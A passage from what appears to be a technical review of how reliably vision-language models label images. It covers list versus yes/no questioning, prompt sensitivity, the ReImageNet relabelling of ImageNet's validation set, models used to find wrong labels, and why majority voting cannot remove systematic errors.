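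The table gives precision and recall, pooled over all categories, for the two forms of the question and for TagLLM, which is built from both. The last two columns are calculated from those figures and the average number of human labels per image (2.9 on COCO and 6.3 on Objects365).

| | Precision | Recall | Extra tags per image | Missed tags per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, full list | 65.6% | 94.8% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
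| COCO, yes/no | 75.8% | 91.7% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| COCO, TagLLM | 83.9% | 88.8% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Objects365, full list | 39.5% | 85.4% | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Objects365, yes/no | 45.6% | 79.6% | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Objects365, TagLLM | 63.4% | 70.8% | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Xie and colleagues attribute the extra tags to the words the model has already written. In text about streets, "bus" is likely to follow "car, traffic light, truck", so the model tends to add it when the picture gives little evidence either way, because a bus would be tiny or half hidden. When the model answers a yes/no question about buses, it has not written such a list first.

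This explanation is plausible, but one of their own results fits it poorly. They split the long list into several shorter ones and compared ways of doing so. If earlier words in a list prompt the model to add their usual companions, then putting cars, trucks and buses in the same short list should produce more wrong labels. Instead, precision was clearly higher when they grouped related categories than when they scattered them or split them at random, and recall was only slightly lower. They suggest that related categories compete within a list, so the model reports only the well-supported ones. Nobody has tested either explanation directly.

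The yes/no form still produces more extra tags than missed ones. *VaPR* (2025) describes a general tendency of vision-language models to answer "yes" too often, and demonstrates it on older LLaVA and Qwen models. Even a slight tendency adds up when a program asks about all 80 COCO categories for each photograph. About 77 of them are absent from a typical image, and Qwen3-VL wrongly answers "yes" for only about 1% of those, but that is enough to make a quarter of its tags wrong.

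### TagLLM

TagLLM uses a list to find candidates and yes/no questions to check them:

1. ChatGPT sorts the categories into groups of things that often appear together.
2. For each group, the vision-language model receives the image and the names in the group, and lists those it sees.
3. A program merges the answers into a set of candidates, usually fewer than a tenth of all categories.
4. The model answers a yes/no question about each candidate, with the category names reworded where they are ambiguous.
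5. The program keeps the candidates that got a "yes".

An object has to pass both checks, so the false tags that remain are mostly those on which both forms of question fail. Recall is lower, because a real object is dropped if it fails either check. On Objects365, TagLLM removes more than half of the extra tags left by yes/no questions alone, but misses about half an object more per image. It takes about a tenth of the computing time because it asks far fewer yes/no questions.

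Xie and colleagues added the parts one at a time to see what each contributed. The scores below are the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 scores, pooled over all categories.

| | COCO | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| Full list only | 77.5 | 54.0 |
| Yes/no only | 83.0 | 58.0 |
| List, then yes/no | 84.8 | 63.1 |
| With grouped lists | 85.6 | 65.3 |
| With reworded category names | 86.3 | 66.9 |

The paper's table of these steps gives 87.9 for the last COCO entry, but that score is from a larger, 30-billion-parameter model. Most of the gain over yes/no questions on Objects365 comes from combining the two forms, which anyone can do without the other refinements.

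The paper's summary puts the quality of ordinary model labels at "about 50% to 80% of human performance". The calculation treats the human labels that came with the datasets as perfect, so "50% of human performance" means an F1 of about 50 against those labels. Xie and colleagues say that the human labels in Objects365 contain many errors. The figure does not compare the models with a human annotator, and it is unknown how close they come to the score one would get on these datasets.

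### Chains of simpler questions

Yes/no questions can also break up a single difficult judgment. In their study of image generators that draw things a prompt only mentions, Huang and colleagues first asked Claude Opus 5 to choose outright among the four categories. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.46. They then replaced the question with a chain of yes/no questions, each in a separate request:

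1. Does the mentioned thing appear in the image?
2. If it does, does it appear in the way the prompt calls for?
3. If it appears in some other way, does it spoil the picture?

Another question is whether the image is otherwise a valid picture of the scene. The answers lead to one category, as in a decision tree. On the researchers' development images, the chain of questions reached a kappa of 0.61.

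The researchers then let the model revise its own questions. In each round it labelled the development images, was shown the ones where it disagreed with people, traced each disagreement to one of the questions and proposed a new wording. They repeated this until agreement stopped improving, and kept the best wording for each type of prompt. Kappa on the development images rose from 0.61 to 0.68.

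The final version scored 0.58 on the held-out images and 0.54 on the 148 of them whose prompts were also new. Part of the later gain therefore probably came from fitting the chain to the development images, but without a held-out score for the unrevised chain, one can't tell how much. A prompt tuned on labelled images is best given its final score on other images. Even 0.54 is better than the 0.46 of the single question, but the two figures come from different sets of images.

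A chain of questions shows where a label went wrong. If the model puts a tiger in the wrong category, its answers show whether it failed to detect the tiger or detected it but misclassified its role. But an error in the first answer leads to the wrong follow-up questions, which cannot correct it.

### Repeating the question

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Kisel and colleagues ran GPT-4o 31 times on the same 625 images with randomness set to the minimum. Its accuracy barely changed between runs, averaging 74.7% with a confidence interval of ±0.2 points. Three open models gave identical answers every time.

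A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same when the answer options are reordered, even though many of its individual labels change. Ranario and colleagues asked their multiple-choice questions with the options in five different orders. The standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the orders was at most 0.6 points, but only 27 to 64% of the questions, depending on the model, got the same answer in all five. About as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Option order doesn't account for all of these changes, because two runs with identical settings produced identical text for only about half of the items.

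*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of reliability. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and 58% of them involve an image. The questions are in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants that change the names, the order of clauses or the picture. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

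If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Six correct answers give 1, but five give only 5/15, or a third. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

The five best models got 96 to 98% of single answers right but averaged 86% on the stricter measure, ranging from 92% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 81% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The weakest of the 18 models got 69% of single answers right and scored 19% on the stricter measure.

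For annotation, the pattern of errors matters more than the drop. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The leading models do much better because their errors cluster on the same questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, which majority voting over repeated runs would not fix.

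On the strict measure, the top nine models scored 83 to 97% on text questions but 64 to 89% on questions with images. Perception errors, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting, made up 73% of all wrong answers. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 42 points higher on mathematical and rule-following questions at its high reasoning setting than at its low one, but only 3 points higher on vision questions.

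These figures don't carry over directly to ordinary tagging. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the benchmark is harder for models than a random set of easy questions would be. Because the variants can change the picture and the answer, the 86% reflects both repeatability and the ability to handle a slightly different task. People also made mistakes. Four people answered each original question, and the researchers dropped any question that fewer than three of them answered correctly. All four were right on 63% of the original questions that remained in the final benchmark.

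### Rewording the question

Xie and colleagues compared the plain "Is there" question with a longer wording, "Carefully examine the image and decide if it contains" the object, and did the same for the list form. The longer wording gave a substantially higher F1 on both datasets and with both forms.

Synonyms can change the result too. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026), a model was asked to pick the region of an image that best fitted a phrase. It picked different regions for "a person" and "a human" on 17% of 263 images. Disagreement was higher between the other phrases in the test, which included "a woman" and "boy with a hat", but those phrases differ in meaning, so this is weak evidence about the effect of wording.

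The best measurements for yes/no labels come from medicine. *PSF-Med* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers "no" when asked about a pneumothorax and "yes" when asked about a collapsed lung, the same condition. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), paraphrasing flipped 14.6% of the answers that MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, gave on 158 chest X-ray questions. Larger general models may well do better, so this rate isn't an estimate for street photographs.

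Both papers also show why consistency alone is a poor goal. When researchers trained MedGemma only to give the same answer to different wordings of a question, it learned to give the same answer to every question. Models that receive only the text of a question, without the X-ray, can also look consistent because they rely on what the answer usually is.

### New versions of a model

Scores can change with the model even when the prompt stays the same. On Kelly and colleagues' strict measure, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74%. The reasoning setting had a similar effect, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 scoring 35% at low effort and 68% at its highest.

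A model upgrade in the middle of a project can make the labels inconsistent. Humanity's First Exam used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select its questions but left it out of the final evaluation, because Google had by then retired it and was sending its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A user who labelled half a collection before such a switch and half after it would have labels from two models under one name. If the two halves came from different cities, the effect of changing models could be mistaken for a difference between the cities. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem, because the user can keep the old version.

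### What this means for premise 2

Premise 2 is false if it covers the form of the question. The same Qwen model produced about 4.2 tags per image with a list and 3.5 with yes/no questions on the same COCO photographs. A researcher counting buses would therefore expect a higher total from the list. Like the instructions given to human annotators, the form of the question is part of how the measurement is defined, and it belongs in any report of the results along with the label set, the matching rule, the batch size and the model version.

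Truly incidental changes to the question, such as reordering the options, affect average accuracy fairly little but often change individual labels. The labels may therefore be good enough for estimating an overall rate, provided the changes don't favour one category or one group of images, but not for deciding whether to remove a particular person's video.

To measure how much labels depend on wording, a user can run a few hundred images through two or three equivalent prompts and count the labels that change. If 10% of the "bicycle" tags change, a 3% difference in cycling between two cities could come from the prompt. This test requires no reference labels, but a low count doesn't mean the labels are right.

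## Wrong human labels and the measured accuracy of models

ImageNet's labels have been the standard for scoring image classifiers since 2012, and about one in eight of them is wrong. The images came from searches for each class name, and crowd workers only had to confirm that an image matched the name shown with it. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had people relabel all 50,000 images in the validation set, which researchers use to test models. Researchers can use the new labels, called ReImageNet, to estimate how much the old ones distorted the scores.

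### Wrong, incomplete and ill-defined labels

A wrong label names something that isn't in the image. One ImageNet photograph labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Another, labeled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder. A non-expert could hardly tell the two snakes apart, and the annotators settled which one it was by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

An incomplete label is true but leaves out other classes in the image. For example, one photograph labeled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a T-shirt, all of which are ImageNet classes, but a model that answers "desk" is marked wrong.

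Other errors come from how the classes are defined. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook computer", and no photograph can show which is right. The "tiger cat" class contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. Kisel and colleagues describe how almost every image in the "black-footed ferret" class shows a domestic ferret, so an earlier relabelling renamed the class "domestic ferret". The new name makes most of those labels correct, although the images are the same. Any error rate for ImageNet therefore depends partly on how the annotators define its classes.

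### How people relabelled ImageNet

Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators, none of them a specialist in identifying species. The work had four stages:

1. The team sorted the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, so that an annotator could concentrate on a few at a time.
2. Before labelling anything, the annotator looked through the images in each class and wrote a definition based on what they showed, with a new name if the old one was misleading.
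3. The annotator drew a box around each object that belonged to any of the 1,000 classes. The software suggested up to five boxes and displayed the 20 classes that OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, ranked highest. Annotators could also answer "not sure" or "none".
4. In a second round, which was still under way when the paper appeared, annotators checked the labels against the finished guidelines, this time with suggestions from generative models.

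At first the annotators tried to label every visible object. They drew boxes around objects a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only from context, and the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The team then limited the task to objects that a viewer notices straight away.

The published counts give this breakdown:

| Original label | Share of the 50,000 images |
|---|---|
| Right, and the only class in the image | 57.4% |
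| Right, but the image shows other classes too | 30.6% |
| Wrong, and the image shows another ImageNet class | 8.3% |
| Wrong, and the image shows no ImageNet class | 3.8% |

The last two rows add up to the 12% of labels that are wrong. In all, 33.3% of images have several valid labels, and for some of these images the original label is not one of the valid ones.

The 33.3% is much higher than the figures from four earlier relabelling projects, which found several labels on 11% to 22% of the images they covered. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to their exhaustive start. People also disagree about which labels are wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ReImageNet with ReaL, a 2020 project in which people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. Both reject the same 3,008 original labels, but ReImageNet alone rejects another 2,402 and ReaL alone another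 4,448. The two projects agree on 86% of images, but kappa calculated from these counts is only about 0.39. The overall share of wrong labels is therefore more trustworthy than the judgement on any one image.

### Accuracy before and after correction

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the 48,114 images that contain at least one ImageNet class. Under the new labels, an answer is correct if it names any class in the image. The last column of the table below, calculated from the scores, shows the net share of each model's apparent errors that disappeared under the new labels.

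| | Original labels | ReImageNet | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (generative) | 72.5% | 77.6% | 5.1 | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL (generative) | 71.0% | 77.0% | 6.1 | 21% |
| Gemma 4 (generative) | 69.5% | 74.9% | 5.4 | 18% |
| SigLIP2-g (matching) | 86.7% | 89.0% | 2.3 | 17% |
| EfficientNet-L2 (trained on ImageNet) | 89.8% | 90.5% | 0.7 | 7% |
| EVA-02 (trained on ImageNet) | 91.3% | 91.4% | 0.05 | 1% |

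Generative models gain the most in percentage points, as Volkov and colleagues emphasise, but these models also had the most errors to begin with. As a share of initial errors, SigLIP2-g gains almost as much as GPT-5.4, and the models trained on ImageNet stand out.

Those models gain little from corrected labels because they have learned patterns in ImageNet's labelling, including some of its mistakes. The original label is valid for 91.4% of the 48,114 images, so a perfect annotator could match at most that share. To reach it, the annotator would have to guess which object the original label named in every photograph with several objects. EVA-02 matched 91.3%, although it gets about 3% of the straightforward images wrong. The published accuracies imply that it reproduced the wrong label on at least a third of the 4,150 wrongly labelled images that show another ImageNet class. When the labels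 are corrected, EVA-02 loses those points and gains about as many on other images.

Guo reports more direct evidence of the same effect. The classifier BEiTv2-L, also tuned on ImageNet, matched the original label on 50.8% of 697 difficult images in which ReImageNet's annotators had found no ImageNet class. Guessing among 1,000 classes would match 0.1%. The annotators may have been wrong about some of these images, and others probably show something that looks like the labelled class, but it is hard to explain matches on half of the images that way.

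The annotators saw model suggestions while they worked, which could have pulled the new labels towards the models' answers and inflated the corrected scores. ReaL provides a check because it was finished before generative models could read images. On the images that have a ReaL label, GPT-5.4 scores 77.5% and EVA-02 91.4% against ReaL, nearly the same as against ReImageNet. The suggestions therefore probably didn't inflate the scores much.

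### Why matching models stay ahead on this list

After the labels are corrected, SigLIP2-g still leads GPT-5.4 by 11 points, and wrong labels don't explain the gap. On images where the original label is the only correct one, SigLIP2-g scores 94.2% and GPT-5.4 scores 80.9%. GPT-5.4 leads only on images where the original label was wrong. Among those with one valid class, it scores 46.1% and SigLIP2-g scores 42.6%.

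Part of the gap probably comes from how the models were asked. SigLIP2-g compares the image with all 1,000 class names and always picks one. Volkov and colleagues asked the generative models an open question and converted each reply to the nearest class name. A reasonable reply may have no good match. In an example from Kisel and colleagues, Qwen3-VL answered "camera lens" for a photograph of a lens cap, but ImageNet has a class for the cap and none for the lens. A prompt with the full list of names might have helped GPT-5.4, but some models did worse with a list in the same team's earlier tests.

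The list of classes is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kisel and colleagues also tested models on 159 photographs of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets that an expert had relabelled. Even with the full list of classes in its prompt, GPT-4o scored 84.3%, while the largest SigLIP 2 model scored 91.8%. The test also closely resembles SigLIP's training task.

Generative models do better when an image contains text that helps identify the object. On 284 single-class images where recognising the object depends on reading text, Qwen3-VL scored 91.6%, compared with 76.0% on all single-class images. SigLIP2-g scored 96.1% on the same 284 images.

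Accepting any class in the image as correct also makes the test easier, so Volkov and colleagues ran some of the models on 38,628 crops that each contained exactly one labelled object. SigLIP2-g scored 78.9%, EVA-02 77.8% and Gemma 4 65.8%. EVA-02 no longer leads SigLIP2-g on this stricter test, but Gemma 4, the generative model, is as far behind as before.

### A blind second look at disputed labels

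The relabelling itself contained mistakes. Kisel and colleagues relabelled part of ImageNet before the full project, then sent 2,972 of those images back to the annotators. These were the hard cases, in which the first round had replaced the original label. For each image, the annotator saw the original label, the first-round label, GPT-4o's answer and SigLIP 2's answer, in random order and without their sources.

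GPT-4o gave a valid answer that differed from the first-round label on about half of the images. When the first-round label for one of these disputed images had a single class, annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own in 52.6% of cases, and kept at least part of the first-round label without adding anything from GPT-4o in 30.9%. When the label had several classes, the corresponding figures were 49.5% and 47.5%. Annotators decided that the first-round label was completely wrong for half of the disputed single-class images.

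This is good evidence that trained people make many mistakes on hard images and that a model's disagreement is a useful reason to check the label again. It doesn't show that GPT-4o is as accurate as a trained annotator, because the disputed images make up only about 5% of those in the first round, and the team selected them for difficulty and then for disagreement. The results also leave out mistakes that GPT-4o and the annotators shared.

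Hiding the sources prevented annotators from favouring an answer because a person or a model had given it, but they could still accept a plausible answer simply because it was on the screen. Adding a fourth answer that was plausible but wrong would have measured that effect. Some labels would also have changed if the annotators had looked again without any suggestions.

### Whether a model alone beats crowd workers

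In Volkov and colleagues' main results, the original crowd-checked labels are valid for 91.4% of the 48,114 images that contain an ImageNet class, and GPT-5.4's answers are valid for 77.6%. They still conclude that "an LLM alone outperforms crowd annotators" unless the people have substantial training or expertise. They hired no crowd workers to compare with a model.

That comparison is unfair to GPT-5.4, however, because the crowd workers answered a different question. They only had to confirm a name for an image that a search for that name had found, while GPT-5.4 had to name the object without a hint.

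Two smaller comparisons support the claim in particular cases. On the 159 photographs of the weasel family, the original labels matched the expert's 70.4% of the time, and GPT-4o's labels matched 84.3% of the time. But earlier work had already found severe labelling problems in the four weasel-family classes, so the result is weak evidence about ImageNet as a whole. On CIFAR-10H, 9 of the 45 combinations of model and prompt that Omar and colleagues tested were at least as accurate as the average annotator. Some models therefore beat typical crowd workers on some tasks, but the general claim remains unproven.

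### Using models to find wrong labels

If models can find wrong labels, they could help correct the reference labels used to score them. Guo tested two vision-language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as model judges, which check whether an existing label is right. Each judge was given an image, its label and up to four alternatives proposed by other classifiers, with a dictionary definition for each class. It could answer that the label was correct, the label was wrong, no ImageNet class was present, or the case was unclear. Guo counted a label as flagged only if both judges rejected it.

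Precision here is the share of flagged labels that really are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that the judges flag.

| Images | Number | Labels that are wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, random | 292 | 11% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet, selected because classifiers failed | 486 | 50% | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet-Hard, photographs from ImageNet | 301 | 32% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
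| ImageNet-Hard, other sources | 143 | 41% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet-A | 140 | 10% | 0.33 | 0.07 |

ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A are benchmarks built from images that earlier models got wrong. Guo scored the first three rows against ReImageNet and the last two against the answers of one volunteer, who didn't see the judges' answers.

The judges' precision was higher on the selected images (0.86) than on random ones (0.68) because half of the selected labels were wrong, which left fewer correct ones to flag by mistake. The judges were no better at recognising correct labels in the selected set. The published rates imply that they wrongly flagged about 11% of the correct labels there, compared with about 3% on random images.

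If the rates for random images held across all 50,000 images, the judges would flag about 3,800 labels, of which about 1,200 would be correct, and would miss about 2,900 wrong labels. Deleting every flagged label would cut the share of wrong labels from 11% to about 6%, but would also remove the 1,200 correct ones.

The fairest comparison for the judges is with another group of people. Scored against ReImageNet in the same way, ReaL's human verdicts have a precision of 0.36 and a recall of 0.56 on the random images, and 0.68 and 0.81 on the selected ones. The two models together therefore match ReImageNet's human corrections about as well as ReaL's earlier ones do. Much of the judges' measured error may be disagreement over what an ImageNet label means.

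On images that eight classifiers had all failed, each judge alone had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.73 to 0.75. Requiring both judges to agree raised precision to 0.83 but lowered recall to 0.66. The modest gain in precision suggests that the two models often produce the same false positives.

On ImageNet-A the judges found 1 of the 14 labels that the volunteer had called wrong. The sample is small, but the upper end of the 95% interval for the share they detect is still only about a third. On control images with known answers, the volunteer accepted 4 of 14 wrong labels but rejected no correct ones, so the 14 labels rejected on ImageNet-A are probably wrong. Guo doesn't explain why the judges missed them. People may have already picked out the clear images when they built ImageNet-A, which would have removed the obvious errors. A judge that does well on one collection may therefore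 do badly on another, and a low number of flags is poor evidence that labels are clean. The same variation makes it hard to correct an estimated error rate for the judges' mistakes.

### Lenient judges

Models also seem to accept doubtful reference answers more readily than people do. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, collected benchmark questions that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger model from the same family got wrong, and needed to separate real failures from bad questions. GPT-5.4 classified 2.6% of 1,300 questions as "bad annotation or ambiguous", and Claude Opus 4.6 classified 10.5% that way. Three of the researchers labelled a sample of 127 by hand, and their majority vote placed 15.7% in the same category.

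GPT-5.4 and Claude agreed with each other on 90.8% of the questions, but their kappa was only 0.30. GPT-5.4 matched the human majority on 88.2% of the sample and Claude on 84.3%. Marking every question as sound would also have scored 84.3%, so Claude did no better than that baseline and GPT-5.4 beat it by five questions.

People agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.65, so the category isn't too vague to use. Most of the questions they rejected came from MME, a benchmark with known annotation problems, and from benchmarks that test specialist knowledge, where the official answer is open to debate. The choice of judge could change an audit's estimate of the share of bad questions in a benchmark by a factor of six.

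### Combining several models

Another approach is to let several models vote on the labels. Pang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *When VLMs Meet Image Classification*, built a system called REVEAL from four older vision-language models and two statistical tools for finding label errors. It works in four steps:

1. Each model or tool proposes labels for an image, and the original label also gets a vote.
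2. On the first 100 images, labels with enough votes become a provisional answer key.
3. Each voter gets a weight based on how well it matches that key, with a penalty for models that propose too many labels.
4. The system adds up the weights behind each label, and keeps the labels that pass a threshold and rank near the top.

On ImageNet, REVEAL flagged 6,546 of the 50,000 labels (13%) as wrong. This is close to ReImageNet's 12%, though the two may have flagged different images. REVEAL also reported missing labels on 35,147 images (70%), more than twice the share for which ReImageNet's annotators found several classes. REVEAL's published settings were permissive, since they kept up to ten labels per image and a label needed support from only one voter.

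REVEAL's results agreed with crowd workers' checks 97.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 56.9% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the original labels are right and REVEAL gives them the most weight in its vote, so the high agreement depends heavily on the labels it was supposed to check. On their own, the four models agreed with the crowd workers 70 to 82% of the time on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, one of the four, BLIP, scored 66.4% by itself, so combining the models made the result worse.

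Pang and colleagues suspect that the human checks were flawed, because workers could confirm only two candidate labels per image. That could explain part of the disagreement, but the models also made clear mistakes. When given a batch of classes that didn't include the right one, they often picked one anyway. Qwen-VL-Plus labelled a porcupine as a "reel". Some "missing labels" reflected uncertainty about which single label was right. The system gave one handwritten digit a 54% chance of being a 9 and a 46% chance of being a 4, although the image contains only one digit.

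### Errors added on purpose

All these studies depend on human opinion to decide which labels are wrong. In *AutoVDC*, Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues (2025) avoided this by adding the errors themselves. The team, mostly at Mercedes-Benz, used KITTI, a set of driving images in which people had drawn boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects. They corrupted about 30% of the annotations in a test set by shifting boxes, swapping classes, deleting boxes and adding boxes around nothing.

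A detector trained on the clean data first flagged places where its predictions differed from the annotations. A vision-language model then received a crop of each flagged place with the box drawn on it, and checked whether the box contained the named object and fitted it well enough. For each type of error, the table gives the share of errors flagged by the detector that the vision-language model also caught.

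| | Wrong class | Misplaced box | Missing box | Extra box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2, off-the-shelf | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2, trained on the task | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

GPT-4.1 caught nearly every wrong class but missed four in ten misplaced boxes. Training an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on corrupted examples with written explanations raised its score on misplaced boxes from 0.14 to 0.90, though the trained model is no longer off-the-shelf. The models tested without such training are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may judge positions better.

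When researchers plant errors in a dataset, they know which labels are wrong, but planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones. Randomly swapping the labels of a car and a pedestrian produces a much more obvious mistake than confusing two species of desert snake. However, the method also found 39 previously unknown errors in KITTI's original annotations, so it isn't limited to planted errors.

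### Scoring a model against imperfect labels

Premise 3, that the human labels used for comparison are right, is false for ImageNet, and the errors don't affect all models equally. GPT-5.4 scores 18.8 points below EVA-02 on the original labels and 13.7 points below it on the corrected ones. Someone using the original labels to choose between a prompted model and a classifier trained on the same kind of labels would therefore overestimate the classifier's advantage. Even on the corrected labels, GPT-5.4 gets more than a fifth of the images wrong.

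Wrong human labels also affect precision and recall. The model tagged 25 of the street photographs as "bicycle", and 10 of those counted as false positives. If three of the 10 do show a bicycle that the human annotators missed, precision rises from 0.60 to 0.72 and recall from 0.75 to 0.78.

Checking only the disagreements can overstate the model's accuracy, though, because it can correct labels in the model's favour but cannot reveal errors that the model shares with the reference labels. Suppose the people and the model both missed four more bicycles half hidden behind parked cars. Recall is then 18 out of 27, or 0.67, lower than the original estimate. To find such bicycles, people have to check a random sample of the photographs on which the model and the reference labels agree.

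## Systematic errors in labelling images

Systematic errors, such as missing bicycles half hidden behind parked cars, tend to recur on every run. Random errors vary between runs, so the model might tag a blurred shape "bicycle" on one run and leave it untagged on the next. Both lower a model's score, but repeating the labelling and taking the most common answer removes only the random errors.

### What a majority vote removes

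Suppose a model answers "Is there a bicycle in this image?" wrongly for 10% of the photographs, and the user runs it five times and keeps the majority answer. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of the five answers are wrong. The chance of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

where 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways in which exactly three or exactly four of the five answers can be wrong. The vote cuts the error rate from 10% to under 1%. If the model gets the same photographs wrong on every run, the vote changes nothing.

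| How the errors fall | Wrong after one run | Wrong after a vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| Independently on each run | 10% | 0.9% |
| Half on the same photographs every time, the rest independently | 10% | 5.1% |
| All on the same photographs every time | 10% | 10% |

Taking the majority vote of repeated runs can increase the error rate. If the model is wrong about half-hidden bicycles 60% of the time, independently on each run, the majority of five runs is wrong 68% of the time, because the majority is more likely to match the answer the model usually gives.

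The same is true of people. Volkov and colleagues note that majority votes among crowd workers reduce random errors but not the workers' shared biases. They cite earlier work in which a single expert label beat the average of ten crowd labels on closely related categories.

### Misleading names and rare categories

Xie and colleagues traced many of Qwen3-VL's false tags to ambiguous category names. "Orange" can be a fruit or a colour, and "apple" a fruit or a technology brand. COCO uses "tie" for a necktie, but the word can mean anything knotted. In Objects365, "mask" means a face mask and "marker" means a marker pen.

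Their system, TagLLM, tries to fix this by rewording the yes/no question. The new wording states what kind of thing the category is (an apple is a type of fruit), lists up to five similar-looking categories to exclude, and replaces the name with a more specific description. On Objects365 this raised the pooled F1 score by only 1.6 points, so either misleading names cause a small part of the total error or the rewording only partly fixes them. The effect on a single category such as "tie" could be much larger.

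Vision-language models make more errors when labelling rare categories. When asked yes/no questions, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 77% precision across the categories of COCO, which were chosen for being common, but 37% across those of Objects365. Recall fell less, from 90% to 76%. The best categories included "person", "car" and "guitar", and the worst included "mask", "tape" and "marker". A larger Qwen model with 30 billion parameters reached only 42% precision on Objects365. Errors in the human labels account for some of the shortfall.

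A model can have low precision on rare objects even if it recognises them well. Suppose it finds 90% of the photographs that contain an object and wrongly answers "yes" for 1% of those that don't. If the object appears in a fifth of all photographs, 96% of the model's "yes" answers are right, but with the same error rates only 31% are right if the object appears in one photograph in 200.

Similar species are hard to label because telling them apart takes expert knowledge. GPT-4o, for example, makes mistakes on the weasel family. Such errors are also hard to measure, because the reference labels need an expert too. Kisel and colleagues therefore left most of the difficult wildlife classes out of their first relabelling.

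### Naming the wrong object, or one that isn't on the list

When a model must give an image only one label, it can recognise everything in the picture and still name the wrong thing. Kisel and colleagues call this saliency bias. For example, Qwen3-VL named the camera lens instead of its cap.

Volkov and colleagues cut out every labelled object in ImageNet's validation images and had models classify each crop separately. Gemma 4 named at least one object correctly in 81.7% of the images, compared with 75.4% when it was shown the whole image and gave one answer. For EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet, the figures were 92.2% and 91.4%. Gemma 4 therefore recognises some labelled objects that it doesn't name when shown the whole image, but the comparison exaggerates the effect because the model gets several chances at an image with several crops.

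Models can also make the opposite error, choosing a listed class when the main object isn't on the list. Kisel and colleagues told models to pick the ImageNet class that best described the main object. InternVL3.5, which gave the fewest out-of-list answers overall, was also the most likely to mislabel an unlisted object. It chose a listed class for 97.5% of the 1,345 images that showed none of them, compared with 75.8% for Qwen3-VL.

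People make this mistake too. Human annotators had labelled the bird in one photograph "albatross", an ImageNet class, while GPT-4o answered "seagull", which isn't one.

In the street photographs, a model would probably label an e-scooter as a "bicycle" or a "motorbike", so an increase in e-scooters could look like an increase in motorbikes. Adding an "other vehicle" category would provide a correct label, but models often choose a plausible wrong label over such an option.

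### Small and half-hidden objects

When an object is tiny or mostly hidden, the model has little visual evidence of it. The model is then prone to naming objects that aren't there when asked for a full list, like the bus in the street scene, and tends to miss the object when asked a yes/no question about it, as Xie and colleagues report.

The cropped images show how much models rely on an object's surroundings. On all 96,051 tight crops, which include many small objects, Gemma 4 was right 59.7% of the time, SigLIP2-g 71.4% and EVA-02 58.0%. On whole images, where naming any labelled object counted as correct, they scored 75.4%, 89.0% and 91.4%. On the crops in Volkov and colleagues' single-object test, which include more of the surroundings, Gemma 4 scored about 6 points higher than on the tight crops and EVA-02 about 20 points higher. Part of that gain comes from leaving out objects with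 overlapping boxes, which are probably harder to label, but the surroundings clearly help.

People also use surroundings to identify objects, as ReImageNet's annotators did with the smallest ones. This usually gives the right answer, since a small blur between two wheels on a cycle path is probably a bicycle, but it fails when the scene leads the annotator to expect something that isn't there.

### Objects that the scene suggests

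Mohammad and Younis (2026) measured this error directly in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*. For each object, they found the five categories most strongly associated with it in a dataset. They then asked about the object in images that contained at least two of those categories but not the object, such as a living room with a television and a sofa but no remote control.

They tested 21 open models on question sets in which about 80% of the questions were misleading in this way. The average model was wrong on 7.8% of the COCO questions, 28.7% of those from OpenImages (another large photo collection) and 26.4% of those from Objects365. The best model was wrong on about 4%, 18% and 18% respectively. These rates are higher than a user would see in ordinary tagging, where most absent objects have nothing to do with the scene. Many of the models were also small or compressed to save memory.

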